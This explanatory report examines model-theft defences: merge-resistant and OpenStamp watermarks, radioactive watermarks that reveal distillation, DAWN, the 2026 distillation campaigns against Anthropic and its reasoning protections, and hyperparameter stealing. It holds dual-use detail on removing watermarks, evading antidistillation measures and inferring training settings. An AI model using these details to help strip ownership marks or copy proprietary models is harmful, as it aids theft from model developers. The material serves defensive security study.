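Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, include merging in the training itself so that the watermark still works at reduced strength. At each step, they temporarily mix the model with its unmarked original in random proportions, measure how well the mixture reproduces the watermark, and adjust the model so that the next mixture reproduces it better.

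They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a false positive rate of 1%. Before any changes, the new watermark was about as detectable in English (98%) as the standard distilled one (99%). They then fine-tuned each marked model into a German specialist and a mathematics specialist, and merged the two equally. The table shows the share of texts in which the detector found the mark, first for the better of the two specialists and then for the merged model.

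| Text | Standard, before merging | Standard, after | Merge-resistant, before | Merge-resistant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| German | 41% | 22% | 40% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 25% | 8% | 29% | 53% |

With this way of merging, the new method improved detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The merged model is also easier to recognise than either specialist, probably because both specialists inherited the same watermark but their fine-tuning changed the weights in different ways, so merging dilutes those changes more than it dilutes the watermark.

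Merge-resistant training also worked for two other text watermarks. When the watermarked models were merged in equal parts with the unmarked original, the two watermarks were detectable in about 7% and 2% of texts with standard training, compared with 88% and 87% with merge-resistant training.

Fine-tuning still does most of the damage to the watermark before the models are merged. After ordinary fine-tuning on German or mathematics, the new watermark fell from 98% to between 34% and 36% in English, and the standard one fell by almost the same amount. Scharff and colleagues aimed to protect the watermark when people merge models for normal reasons, so their results provide little evidence about whether it would survive a thief who retrains the model to remove it.

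### OpenStamp

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, put the watermark in the last layer, the table of numbers that turns the model's internal vector into logits. They add a second table to it, built so that the internal vector selects among a limited number of green lists according to the meaning of the text so far. A paraphrase with the same meaning should then select similar lists. The detector compares how probable the text is under the marked model and under the secret original:

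score = average of log(marked probability / original probability) over all tokens

This uses more information than counting green tokens, because a token that the watermark made much more likely adds more to the score than one it barely affected.

On Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B, the detector found at least 99% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. After a language model paraphrased the texts, the detector still found 91% for Llama-2-7B and 79% for Mistral 7B. Detection rates in the other 2026 measurements of paraphrased text were much lower, from under 10% to about 60%. This paraphraser may have changed the texts less, though, since even the distilled green-list mark remained detectable in 60% of texts.

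Quantisation had no noticeable effect on detection of the OpenStamp watermark. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, detection for Llama-2-7B stayed at 100% when the model continued news articles but fell to 70% when it answered instructions. This was still much better than the distilled green-list watermark, for which detection fell to 9% on the same answers. The 70% figure is the more relevant one for chatbots, because they mostly answer instructions.

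Bakshi and colleagues also tried to remove the mark deliberately. Fine-tuning with LoRA on web text weakened every watermark they tested, though OpenStamp's declined more slowly than the others. Replacing the last layer and training a new one was a poor option for a thief, because the model's writing was still close to useless after 800 million tokens of training. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text looks to another language model, was 352, compared with 15 for the marked model.

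The scheme depends on keeping the original last layer secret. Anyone who has both the original and the watermarked layer can subtract one from the other and recover the watermark, so an owner who has already published an unmarked model can't protect it this way.

### Many texts from one suspect

An owner can learn more about a model than the detection rate for single texts suggests, because the owner can request as many texts as the service will sell. The detector flags 47% of the merged model's English texts, so Pellworth would expect about nine positives in 20 texts. An unrelated model with a 1% false positive rate would produce five or more positives in 20 texts only about once in 730,000 tries. Even a detection rate of 8% would give about 16 positives in 200 texts, compared with about two from an unrelated model.

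This works only if the false positive rate holds for the suspect model. Bakshi and colleagues set their threshold using news articles from a standard dataset, and they acknowledge that typical scores for unmarked text vary with its source. Before accusing a rival, Pellworth would have to run the detector on many unrelated models, especially ones trained on similar data. Even then, a positive result would not prove that the rival copied the owner's weights, because a model can also pick up a text watermark by training on marked text.

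## Does a watermark reveal that a rival trained on a model's answers?

A watermark can reveal that a rival trained on a model's answers if the answers carried it when the rival collected them. The rival's model picks up a faint trace of the watermark, which the owner can find by testing enough of that model's output, even if only a few per cent of the training text was watermarked. So far, this has mostly been shown in the laboratory. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models in February 2026, the evidence it described came from account records and network traffic.

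### How a student inherits the mark

Suppose a rival buys 100,000 drafts from Pellworth and trains its own model on them. Researchers call Pellworth's model the teacher and the rival's model the student. Pellworth's watermark puts "will" on the green list after "Supplier", so the drafts contain "Supplier will" more often than they would without it. Training makes each token of the training text more probable in its context, so the student also becomes more likely to write "will" after "Supplier", even if the rival doesn't know the watermark exists.

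*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, a 2024 study led by researchers at Meta, calls text radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. The trace is weak because the trained model, or student, learns green lists only for the contexts in its training data. Knowing the green list after "Supplier" doesn't help predict the list after "Buyer". If the two preceding tokens set the list, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion contexts, and a training set of 14 million tokens can contain at most 14 million of them. An ordinary detector applied to a few of the student's replies mostly counts tokens in contexts whose green lists the student never learned.

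### Testing the student

The Meta team had a watermarked Llama-2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They mixed these with unmarked ones in various proportions and fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1, on each mixture. The watermark did little harm to Llama-1's performance. It averaged 15.7% on four tests when trained on fully marked data and 15.8% when trained on unmarked data, although the marked data lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.6 percentage points.

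If the owner can reach the student only through an API, it sends the student questions like those the teacher answered. It counts green tokens only where the preceding tokens appear often in the teacher's marked text, since other positions add mostly noise. If the owner can see the student's logits, it can instead run the teacher's marked text through the student and check which token the student would choose next at each position. This method needs less text because it recreates the contexts in which the teacher picked green tokens. The researchers scored 225,000 tokens this way and 600,000 through the API, using about 10,000 API queries.

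Testing a large number of tokens makes a weak signal detectable. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 600,000 tokens from an unrelated model should include about 150,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 335. A surplus of at least 1,430 would occur by chance only once in 100,000 tests, even though it raises the green share only from 25% to 25.24%. The same increase would add about half a green token to a single 200-token draft.

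A test this sensitive can easily give false positives, because the questions contain marked text and a student often repeats phrases from them. The researchers therefore counted each combination of tokens only once and ignored contexts that had already appeared in the prompt. The p-value is the probability that a student never trained on marked data would score at least as high. Without these rules, the API test gave such a student an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, a strong false positive. With them, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

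The table shows how the result depends on the share of marked training data, access to the student model, and whether the owner kept the text it sold to the rival.

| Text the owner has | With the student's logits | Through an API only |
|---|---|---|
| The text it sold to the rival | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
| Only similar text from its own model | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked |

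The bottom row is more realistic if the rival uses other people's accounts to hide its identity. But even a poor guess about which text the rival used can help. With 5% marked data and access to logits, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on only one in a thousand of the passages the owner tested, and below 10⁻³⁰ when it had trained on one in ten.

The owner also has to use prompts that resemble the data the rival collected. For a student trained on marked English articles, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in other languages. An owner who doesn't know what the rival collected can run several tests and combine the results.

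A positive result shows that marked text was in the training data, but not who put it there. Pellworth's customers may have published their contracts, and a rival that collected web pages would have picked up the watermark without sending Pellworth any queries. The marked text could also have come from people hired to write training examples, who sometimes use a chatbot. Pellworth would still need records connecting the rival to the purchases.

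### Weakening the inherited mark

Detection in the student depends heavily on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses to set its green list. When all the training data was watermarked and the Meta team scored 30,000 tokens through an API, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. All three versions were about equally easy to detect in the teacher's own text. Using fewer preceding tokens means there are fewer possible contexts, so the student sees each one more often in training.

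The student's training also affects how strongly the watermark shows up. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸, because the student fitted the marked text more closely. Fine-tuning with a version of LoRA, instead of training all the weights, gave a p-value of 10⁻¹¹.

A rival might try to remove the trace with further training. The researchers took a student model trained on 10% marked data and fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people. The p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still only one in 100 million. This looks better for owners than the tests on open-weight models, where fine-tuning on web text made the mark undetectable in most texts. But those tests checked each text separately, while this one pooled thousands. An owner who can query a model many times can therefore detect a mark that is too weak to identify in a single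 document.

Rewriting the training text is a more serious threat. The Meta team expected rephrasing to weaken the trace but did not test it. In the earlier example of a paraphrased draft, about a fifth of the surplus green tokens remained. A training set made up entirely of such paraphrases should leave roughly the same trace as one in which a fifth of the text was marked, and the API test worked when only a tenth was marked. So paraphrasing that hides the watermark in every individual draft may not hide it in a student trained on those drafts. If the paraphraser removes the whole surplus, the student will not pick up the watermark.

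*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that rewriting a teacher's answers need not damage the student trained on them, so a rival may have less reason to avoid it. The researchers had a weak model expand shortened versions of a teacher's reasoning into longer explanations, then trained a student on the result. This student at first did worse than one trained on the original reasoning, but the difference almost disappeared after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the habits that led to correct answers. The experiments covered only small models and mathematics, and the team did not measure watermarks, though they describe subtle patterns in text as brittle when someone rephrases it.

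It is hard to say how reinforcement learning itself would affect an inherited watermark, because it rewards correct answers regardless of the colour of their tokens and so doesn't particularly favour keeping the watermark or losing it.

A watermark made of facts should survive rewording better than one made of word choices. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-based watermark for copyright holders who want to know whether a model has trained on their text. The holder adds passages about an invented entity to the text, then asks the model about that entity through an API. In the experiments, the model still gave the invented facts after further pretraining and fine-tuning. Pellworth could not safely use this method in its customers' contracts, because an invented fact there might cost someone money.

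### Two designs from image classifiers

Owners of image classifiers faced the same problem earlier, since a thief who trains a surrogate never queries the secret triggers.

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) makes watermark triggers out of the thief's own queries. Its software sits between the model and its clients and gives a wrong answer to a small share of queries, at most 0.43% in the paper's examples. A secret key and the input together determine whether to alter an answer and which wrong class to return. Anyone who submits the same picture again gets the same answer, so repeating queries doesn't expose the altered answers. The owner records each client's altered answers. If a suspect model reproduces enough of them, the owner learns that the model is a copy and which client's queries were used to train it.

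For a classifier with ten classes, the researchers used 109 altered answers and required a suspect model to repeat more than half of them before an owner could accuse it. They chose these numbers so that an owner could check a model against the records of a million clients with less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of wrongly accusing an unrelated model. Surrogate models made with two known extraction methods repeated between 71% and 100% of the altered answers.

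Szyller and colleagues found that a thief could remove the mark without losing accuracy, either by fine-tuning the surrogate or by copying it, but only with plenty of suitable pictures. *DynaMarks* (2022) adds that DAWN requires a server the owner can trust and is weak against a thief who compares the answers to several nearly identical pictures.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) keeps the secret triggers but changes how the model learns them. The researchers first trained a small network to read handwritten digits and recognise a trigger, and found that it used largely different neurons for each task. A thief who copies only the digit reading therefore does not copy the watermark. Their method forces the network to use the same neurons for both tasks.

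To do this, they measure how thoroughly the network mixes triggers with ordinary pictures of the class it must assign to them:

entanglement = −average of log(closeness to own group / closeness to both groups)

A picture's closeness to a group is the sum of exp(−d²/T) over the group's members, where d is the distance between the network's internal representations of two pictures and T controls how quickly closeness fades with distance. If the network keeps the groups far apart, the ratio is 1 and the entanglement is 0. If it completely mixes two groups of equal size, the ratio is about a half and the entanglement is about 0.69. Training raises the entanglement so that copying the model's normal behaviour tends to copy the watermark too.

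Surrogates kept more than 38% of the planted answers on average, compared with less than 10% for an ordinary trigger set. The marked models lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average. Jia and colleagues could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries, but that standard allows one false accusation in 20 and is far looser than DAWN's. In the 2021 test of eleven schemes, transfer learning combined with label smoothing removed both this mark and DAWN's.

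### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had conducted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The targets included reasoning, programming and using software tools. According to Anthropic, distillation lets a competitor acquire such abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. It also argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

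Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and shared infrastructure. Other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic traced the request data to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's announcement does not mention watermarks.

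This evidence is about who collected the answers. A watermark could have helped show whether a particular released model was trained on them. Some of the accused companies publish their weights, which would allow the stronger version of the radioactivity test, and Anthropic could compare the models with the text it had sent to the suspect accounts. But the test works only if those answers carried a watermark, and they might have been a tiny share of the training data. At a generous 10,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would be about 0.005% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. The share could be much higher in a later fine-tuning stage.

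DAWN would have had trouble tracing the clients. Szyller and colleagues considered a few dozen colluding accounts, and calculated that one of their models could cope with 35 while altering fewer than 1% of answers. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. If the software altered one answer in a thousand, most accounts would receive no altered answers or only one. The owner could still test for the altered answers as a group, but would first have to work out which accounts belonged together, and by then much of the tracing would already have been done using account records.

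OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

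DeepSeek had faced such allegations in early 2025. Javaheri and colleagues describe those as rebutted, citing the DeepSeek team's own paper in *Nature* and the journal's news coverage. That rebuttal predates the 2026 accusations, so it does not address the accounts Anthropic described.

There are reasons to treat the details with some care. Anthropic's announcement describes its evidence but includes no logs that an outsider could check, and it uses the findings to support export controls on chips, a policy the company already favoured. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's own complaint is that the three companies breached its terms of service. (Whether such a breach is also unlawful is a separate question.)

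The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of its models, but the stated period can't be right for those two. The error makes the advisory less reliable as a record of which American models DeepSeek used to train each of its own, but it doesn't refute the accusation.

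### Making the answers harder to learn from

A watermark helps only after the rival has trained its model, so companies have put more visible effort into stopping rivals from collecting answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. That figure refers to reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before. The count would not include campaigns that Anthropic has not detected.

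Distillers want the reasoning a model writes before its answer because that reasoning teaches a student model how to reach the answer. Anthropic compared two student models, according to a Chinese news report, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The one trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, and the one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

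Anthropic encrypts the model's full reasoning and returns it to the customer, who sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue. Distillers had found ways to expose the reasoning by altering the conversation around it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy, which is that the API now checks whether the conversation before the reasoning is unchanged. If it has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the reasoning. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. The change applies to all accounts on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four others. It requires some honest developers to rewrite their software.

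Other defences target the customer rather than the text. According to 许, software that looks for extraction attempts wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

An Oxford-led study by Javaheri and colleagues shows why protecting the full reasoning may not be enough. Most studies judge a defence by testing the student straight after distillation, but a capable rival would probably continue with reinforcement learning. When the team did this with small students, those trained on reasoning reconstructed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini summaries did about as well as those trained on the full reasoning. The team had no full reasoning from Gemini Flash 3.6 for comparison. If Anthropic measured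 its 8.6-point gap straight after distillation, further training might also remove some of it. However, Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics rather than programming, and used reinforcement learning only on students of up to three billion parameters.

They found the same problem with antidistillation sampling, which alters a teacher's word choices so that students learn badly from its text. They tried three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first, but after reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions had almost caught up with one trained on normal text. Only the strongest version did lasting damage, and it made the teacher's answers too poor for a company to sell.

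The US agencies nevertheless recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is more practical than altering everyone's, because honest customers still get good answers, but it requires identifying the distillers first. Researchers are also looking for cheaper alterations. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style and structure of the teacher's reasoning. Student models trained on the altered text did worse at school mathematics. Rewriting the text with DIPPER, the paraphraser that removed most text watermarks in an earlier test, did not restore their performance. But DIPPER dates from 2023, and a current language model might rewrite the text more thoroughly.

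Javaheri and colleagues expect more from defences that examine many requests together. A single request for a proof may come from a student or a distiller, and leaving steps out of the proof would harm both. Thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts are easier to recognise, although distillers spread their traffic to avoid detection. Refusing whole categories of request can also work where the subject is dangerous enough to justify it. Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped one attempt to copy Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities.

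These measures cost the company that adopts them revenue, because distillers pay for what they use. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. If other providers don't do the same, a distiller can switch to a model with weaker protection.

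## Can training hyperparameters be worked out from a finished model?

An attacker can work out some training hyperparameters from a finished model, and can do so almost exactly for some simple models. In 2018 Wang and Gong showed how to calculate λ, the regularisation strength, from a model's weights and its training data. Other researchers have inferred settings such as the batch size from the outputs of image classifiers and from plots in published papers. These methods are a much smaller threat to the large language models of 2026, because developers keep the training data secret and stop training before the weights have converged.

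### Solving for the regularisation strength

The attack starts from the expression that many algorithms minimise in training:

loss + λ × penalty

where the penalty is the regularisation term. Typically the loss would fall if a weight grew a little more, while the penalty would fall if the weight shrank. At the minimum, these two effects cancel out. Let b be the list of the loss's gradients, one per weight, which measure how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let a be the same list for the penalty. At the minimum,

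b + λa = 0

An attacker who has the weights and the training data can calculate both b and a, which leaves λ as the only unknown. There is one equation for each weight, so a single weight would be enough. But real training usually stops slightly short of the minimum, and the equations then give slightly different values of λ. Wang and Gong therefore choose the λ that makes the entries of b + λa as small as possible overall, measured by the sum of their squares. That sum is smallest when aᵀb + λaᵀa = 0, where aᵀb means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The estimate is therefore

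λ̂ = −(aᵀa)⁻¹aᵀb

Suppose Pellworth predicts how many hours a lawyer will need to review a contract by multiplying the contract's length by a single weight, w. It has two training examples, with lengths x = (1, 2) and review times y = (2, 4). It uses ridge regression, in which the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and sets λ to 1. Training then minimises

(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)² + w²

Without the last term, the best weight would be 2, which fits both examples perfectly. The penalty lowers it to 10/6, or about 1.667. An attacker who knows this weight and the two examples calculates b = 10w − 20 = −3.333 and a = 2w = 3.333. The formula returns λ̂ = 3.333/3.333 = 1, the value Pellworth chose.

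If Pellworth publishes the weight as 1.7, b becomes −3 and a becomes 3.4, so the formula gives an estimate of 0.88. Wang and Gong proved that the estimate is exact when the weights are at a minimum, and that for small deviations the error grows in proportion to the distance from that minimum. In this example, each 0.01 added to the weight lowers the estimate by about 0.036.

The attacker needs to know the training data and the algorithm, meaning the exact loss and penalty. They also need the model's weights, but for simple models they can often steal these first by querying the model and solving equations. The attack fails if they don't know the algorithm, because logistic regression with one value of λ can produce the same weights as a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, with a different value. The attacker then couldn't tell from the weights which one the developer used.

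The method also works when an algorithm has more than one penalty. Elastic net, for example, penalises both the squares and the absolute sizes of the weights, with a separate hyperparameter for each. The list a becomes a table with one column per penalty, and the same calculation gives both hyperparameters.

### Six datasets and a test on Amazon's service

Wang and Gong tested the attack on six public datasets, each with 100 to about 45,000 examples and 4 to 529 features. They tried values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. For regression algorithms, the estimates were off by less than one part in 10,000. Ridge regression gave the most accurate results because a formula yields its exact minimum, whereas most other algorithms only approach theirs. The attack also worked on three-layer neural networks and on models whose weights the researchers had first stolen through queries.

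Researchers have used hyperparameter stealing to save money on a cloud service that charges for computing time. In their method, train-steal-retrain, the customer has the service tune a model on a small sample, calculates the hyperparameter λ from that model, then reuses λ for the full training run.

The test on Amazon Machine Learning used a dataset about bank customers and logistic regression. SigOpt, a separate tuning service, chose λ. Amazon did not reveal the model's weights, so the researchers recovered them with 200 queries, which cost two cents in total. They compared three ways of getting a model:

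| Method | Data used to choose λ | Data used for the final model | Cost | Relative accuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | All | All | $1.02 | – |
| Small sample only | 15% | 15% | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Train-steal-retrain | 3% | All | $0.16 | 0.92% |

The last column shows the difference in accuracy as a share of the first model's accuracy. If the full search produced a model with 90% accuracy, an error of 5.1% would mean the other model's accuracy was about 85.4%, and an error of 0.92% would mean it was about 89.2%.

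Train-steal-retrain did better than training only on the small sample, at about the same price. This is because an unrepresentative sample can affect only λ in train-steal-retrain, and a slightly wrong λ does little harm, whereas training only on the sample also lets it determine the weights.

The attack saved only 86 cents in this test, but larger datasets bring larger savings because the cost of searching for λ grows faster than the dataset. In simulations, train-steal-retrain needed about an eighth of the computation for ridge regression on one dataset and about a fifteenth for a support vector machine on another, with almost no loss of accuracy. The attack makes sense only for customers who can't run the search on their own computers, and only if a small sample is enough to find λ but too small to train a good model.

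### Why rounding protects some models better than others

A service can make the attack less accurate by rounding the weights before sharing them. Wang and Gong found that rounding to one decimal place changed every model's performance by less than 2% and made every estimate of λ worse. On a diabetes dataset, the error grew by a factor of about 10¹¹ for ridge regression but only about 100 for LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares.

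The difference comes from a, the list of penalty gradients. In ridge regression, each entry of a is twice the weight. Weights are often small, so the formula divides by a small number and magnifies any error in b. If every weight is about 0.1, an error in b becomes five times as large in the estimate. In LASSO, each entry of a is 1 or −1, depending on the weight's sign, so a small weight does not magnify the error. Rounding also leaves the sign unchanged unless it turns the weight into zero, and the attack skips weights that are zero.

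Ridge regression loses this advantage when the weights are large. Pellworth's weight is above 1, and the rounding error that moved the ridge estimate by 0.12 would move a LASSO estimate by 0.33. The factor of 10¹¹ also exaggerates the protection, because the attack on ridge regression starts with almost no error, so nearly any disturbance increases it by a huge factor. The better evidence is that an attacker could still estimate LASSO's λ to within about 0.1% after rounding to one decimal.

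Even where rounding makes the estimate inaccurate, a customer may not need a precise one. When the simulated service rounded its weights to one decimal, train-steal-retrain on a support vector machine still needed only a sixth of the usual computation, with an accuracy error below about 0.1%, though the customer's first sample had to be 10% of the data instead of 1%.

### Inferring settings from a model's answers

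Many hyperparameters affect the path training takes but do not appear in the expression it minimises, so they are also absent from the equation that holds at the minimum. Examples are the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Wang and Gong left such settings to later work. To infer them, an attacker can train many models with known settings and learn what traces each setting leaves.

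*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) predicted networks' training settings from their outputs, using 10,000 small networks that read handwritten digits. The networks varied in design, optimiser, batch size and training data, and the researchers discarded any that were less than 98% accurate. Training took about five minutes per network, or 40 days for all of them on one graphics chip. The researchers then showed the same 100 images to 5,000 of the networks and recorded the probability each network gave to each digit. They trained a separate classifier to predict a network's settings from its 1,000 probabilities.

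On 1,000 networks it had not seen, this classifier was right 73.4% of the time on average across 12 attributes, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Some attributes were much easier to infer than others, and accuracy was 94.6% for whether training had used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. When the researchers designed images to draw out the differences between networks, the average rose to 80.1%.

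Most of this information is in the probabilities. When the networks returned only the most likely digit, average accuracy fell to 39.5%, and accuracy on the optimiser and the batch size fell almost to chance. Networks that read digits well nearly always give the same most likely digit, but they differ more on the least likely one. Returning only the least likely digit gave an average accuracy of 54.4%.

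The attacker also has to guess roughly what kind of model the target is. In one test, the classifier was trained on networks that used two optimisers and batch sizes of 64 and 128, while the targets used a third optimiser and a batch size of 256. On the remaining attributes, the classifier kept 64% of its usual advantage over chance, or 70% with the specially designed images. All the networks had the same learning rate, so the experiment does not show whether a model's answers reveal it.

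An attacker may not need the true settings if similar ones serve the same purpose. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who wants to know whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains imitation models with various settings and keeps the settings whose output scores are most like the target's. This worked as well as knowing the real settings, and significantly better than choosing the settings that gave the most accurate imitations. A model's scores therefore contain usable information about how the developer trained it, although the matching settings may not be the ones the developer used.

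*Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions. An attacker with only black-box access generates situations in which models with different settings behave differently, then infers a model's settings from the actions it takes. Accuracy exceeded 90% for models trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to balance a pole on a moving cart. That is a very simple task, and how impressive the figure is depends on the number of candidate values, since guessing between two would be right half the time.

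### Inferring settings from published plots

An attacker may not have to query the model. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) inferred training settings from two kinds of plot that researchers often publish. One is a t-SNE scatter plot, which places pictures close together if the model represents them similarly. The other is a loss plot, which tracks the model's errors during training. For each of three image collections, the team trained 2,250 models with known settings, then trained an image classifier to recognise those settings from the models' plots. They tested it on plots from another 750 models.

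The table shows accuracy in these two studies, with the accuracy expected from guessing in brackets. Ranges cover the three image collections.

| Study | What the attacker sees | Optimiser | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Top answer for 100 images | 36% (33%) | 35% (33%) |
| Oh and colleagues | Probabilities for 100 images | 72% (33%) | 50% (33%) |
| Oh and colleagues | Probabilities for 100 designed images | 79% (33%) | 54% (33%) |
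| Zhang and colleagues | Scatter plot | 73–97% (50%) | 53–61% (25%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Loss plot with axes | 84–99.7% (50%) | 87–91% (25%) |

The loss plots probably reveal more because they record the training itself. The classifier relied mostly on the part of the curve from roughly the first two passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the scatter plots reveal the optimiser because it affects how many of the model's internal signals are zero. On CIFAR-10, the share of zeros was 53% with one optimiser and 69% with the other. On the dataset where the attack was least accurate, the shares were nearly the same.

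These accuracies assume that the attacker has pictures much like those the target model learned from. When the team trained the attack on one collection and tested it on another, it recognised which of six network designs had produced a scatter plot only 22.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Adding models trained on the second collection, equal to 5% of the original number, raised this to 60.3%. The attack was also weaker on custom networks that differed only in details. It identified their batch size 37.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

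Altering the plots offers little protection against an attacker who expects it. Smoothing the loss curves cut the attack's accuracy in inferring network design from 87% to 45%, but accuracy returned to 84% when the attacker also trained on smoothed curves. Removing the weaker signals before drawing the scatter plots also failed once the attacker trained on plots altered the same way.

Papers often state their hyperparameters next to the plots, so in many cases there is nothing to steal. But of the 37 security papers Zhang and colleagues found that used machine learning and had published code, only 13 had released both weights and hyperparameters. Working out hyperparameters from a finished model could therefore help a reader check a paper's claims. It could also help a company look for signs that a competitor has copied its settings.

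Settings leave traces in other published material too. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) inferred design choices of image classifiers without access to the classifiers, using pictures subtly altered to fool them.

### How far this reaches large language models

Suppose a rival downloads Pellworth's leaked weights and wants to know how strongly Pellworth regularised them. For a language model, this setting is usually called weight decay, because it shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Wang and Gong's formula requires b, which the rival can't calculate without the training data, and most developers keep that data secret.

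The formula needs the whole training set or at least a representative sample, which a rival might try to recover from the weights. Habani (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, reconstructed training examples from small image networks using conditions of the same kind as b + λa = 0. This worked for networks trained with the optimisers SGD and Muon, while networks trained with Adam appeared consistently more resistant. Recovering some images from a small classifier is still far short of recovering the trillions of tokens used to train a language model.

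Even a rival who has the data would need about as much computing as a complete pass of training to find b exactly, because they would have to run all of it through the model and calculate the gradients. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that would mean processing 33 trillion tokens. Using a sample would take less computing but would give only an approximate b.

A more basic obstacle is that developers of language models do not normally train them to a minimum of the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) starts from a recipe with a single pass through the data, and the loss may still be falling when that pass ends. The formula then treats the effect of unfinished training as regularisation. If the weight in Pellworth's one-weight model starts at zero and climbs towards 1.667, but training stops at 1.5, the formula returns 1.67 instead of 1. If training stops at 1, it returns 5.

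The optimiser causes a similar error. AdamW, a common choice for language models, rescales the gradient for each weight and applies weight decay separately. Even if training continued until the weights stopped changing, the decay would balance the rescaled gradient, so b + λa would generally not be zero.

The rival could also guess the weight decay, and would first try the standard value, which takes no effort. The recipe in *Pre-training under infinite compute* uses a standard weight decay of 0.1 and tunes only the learning rate. The same study found that tuning the weight decay helps when a model sees its data many times, so a developer who has found a better value does have something to hide.

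Learning from other models becomes expensive when the models are large. Oh and colleagues could train thousands of digit classifiers because each took five minutes. For classifiers of ImageNet photographs, they had to use 19 ready-made networks and predicted only which of five design families a network belonged to, with 90.4% accuracy against 20% for guessing. A rival who wanted to infer a language model's learning rate this way would need many language models trained with different learning rates. Anyone who can afford such a collection can use it to find good settings directly, as Li and colleagues did for over $1 million, and has little need to steal Pellworth's.

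The rival could save money by training small models and applying what they reveal to a large one, but the tests on unfamiliar networks and unfamiliar pictures suggest that accuracy would suffer. An API that returns only text also withholds the probabilities on which Oh's attack mostly relied. (A long text contains far more information than a single digit, so the comparison is a rough one.)

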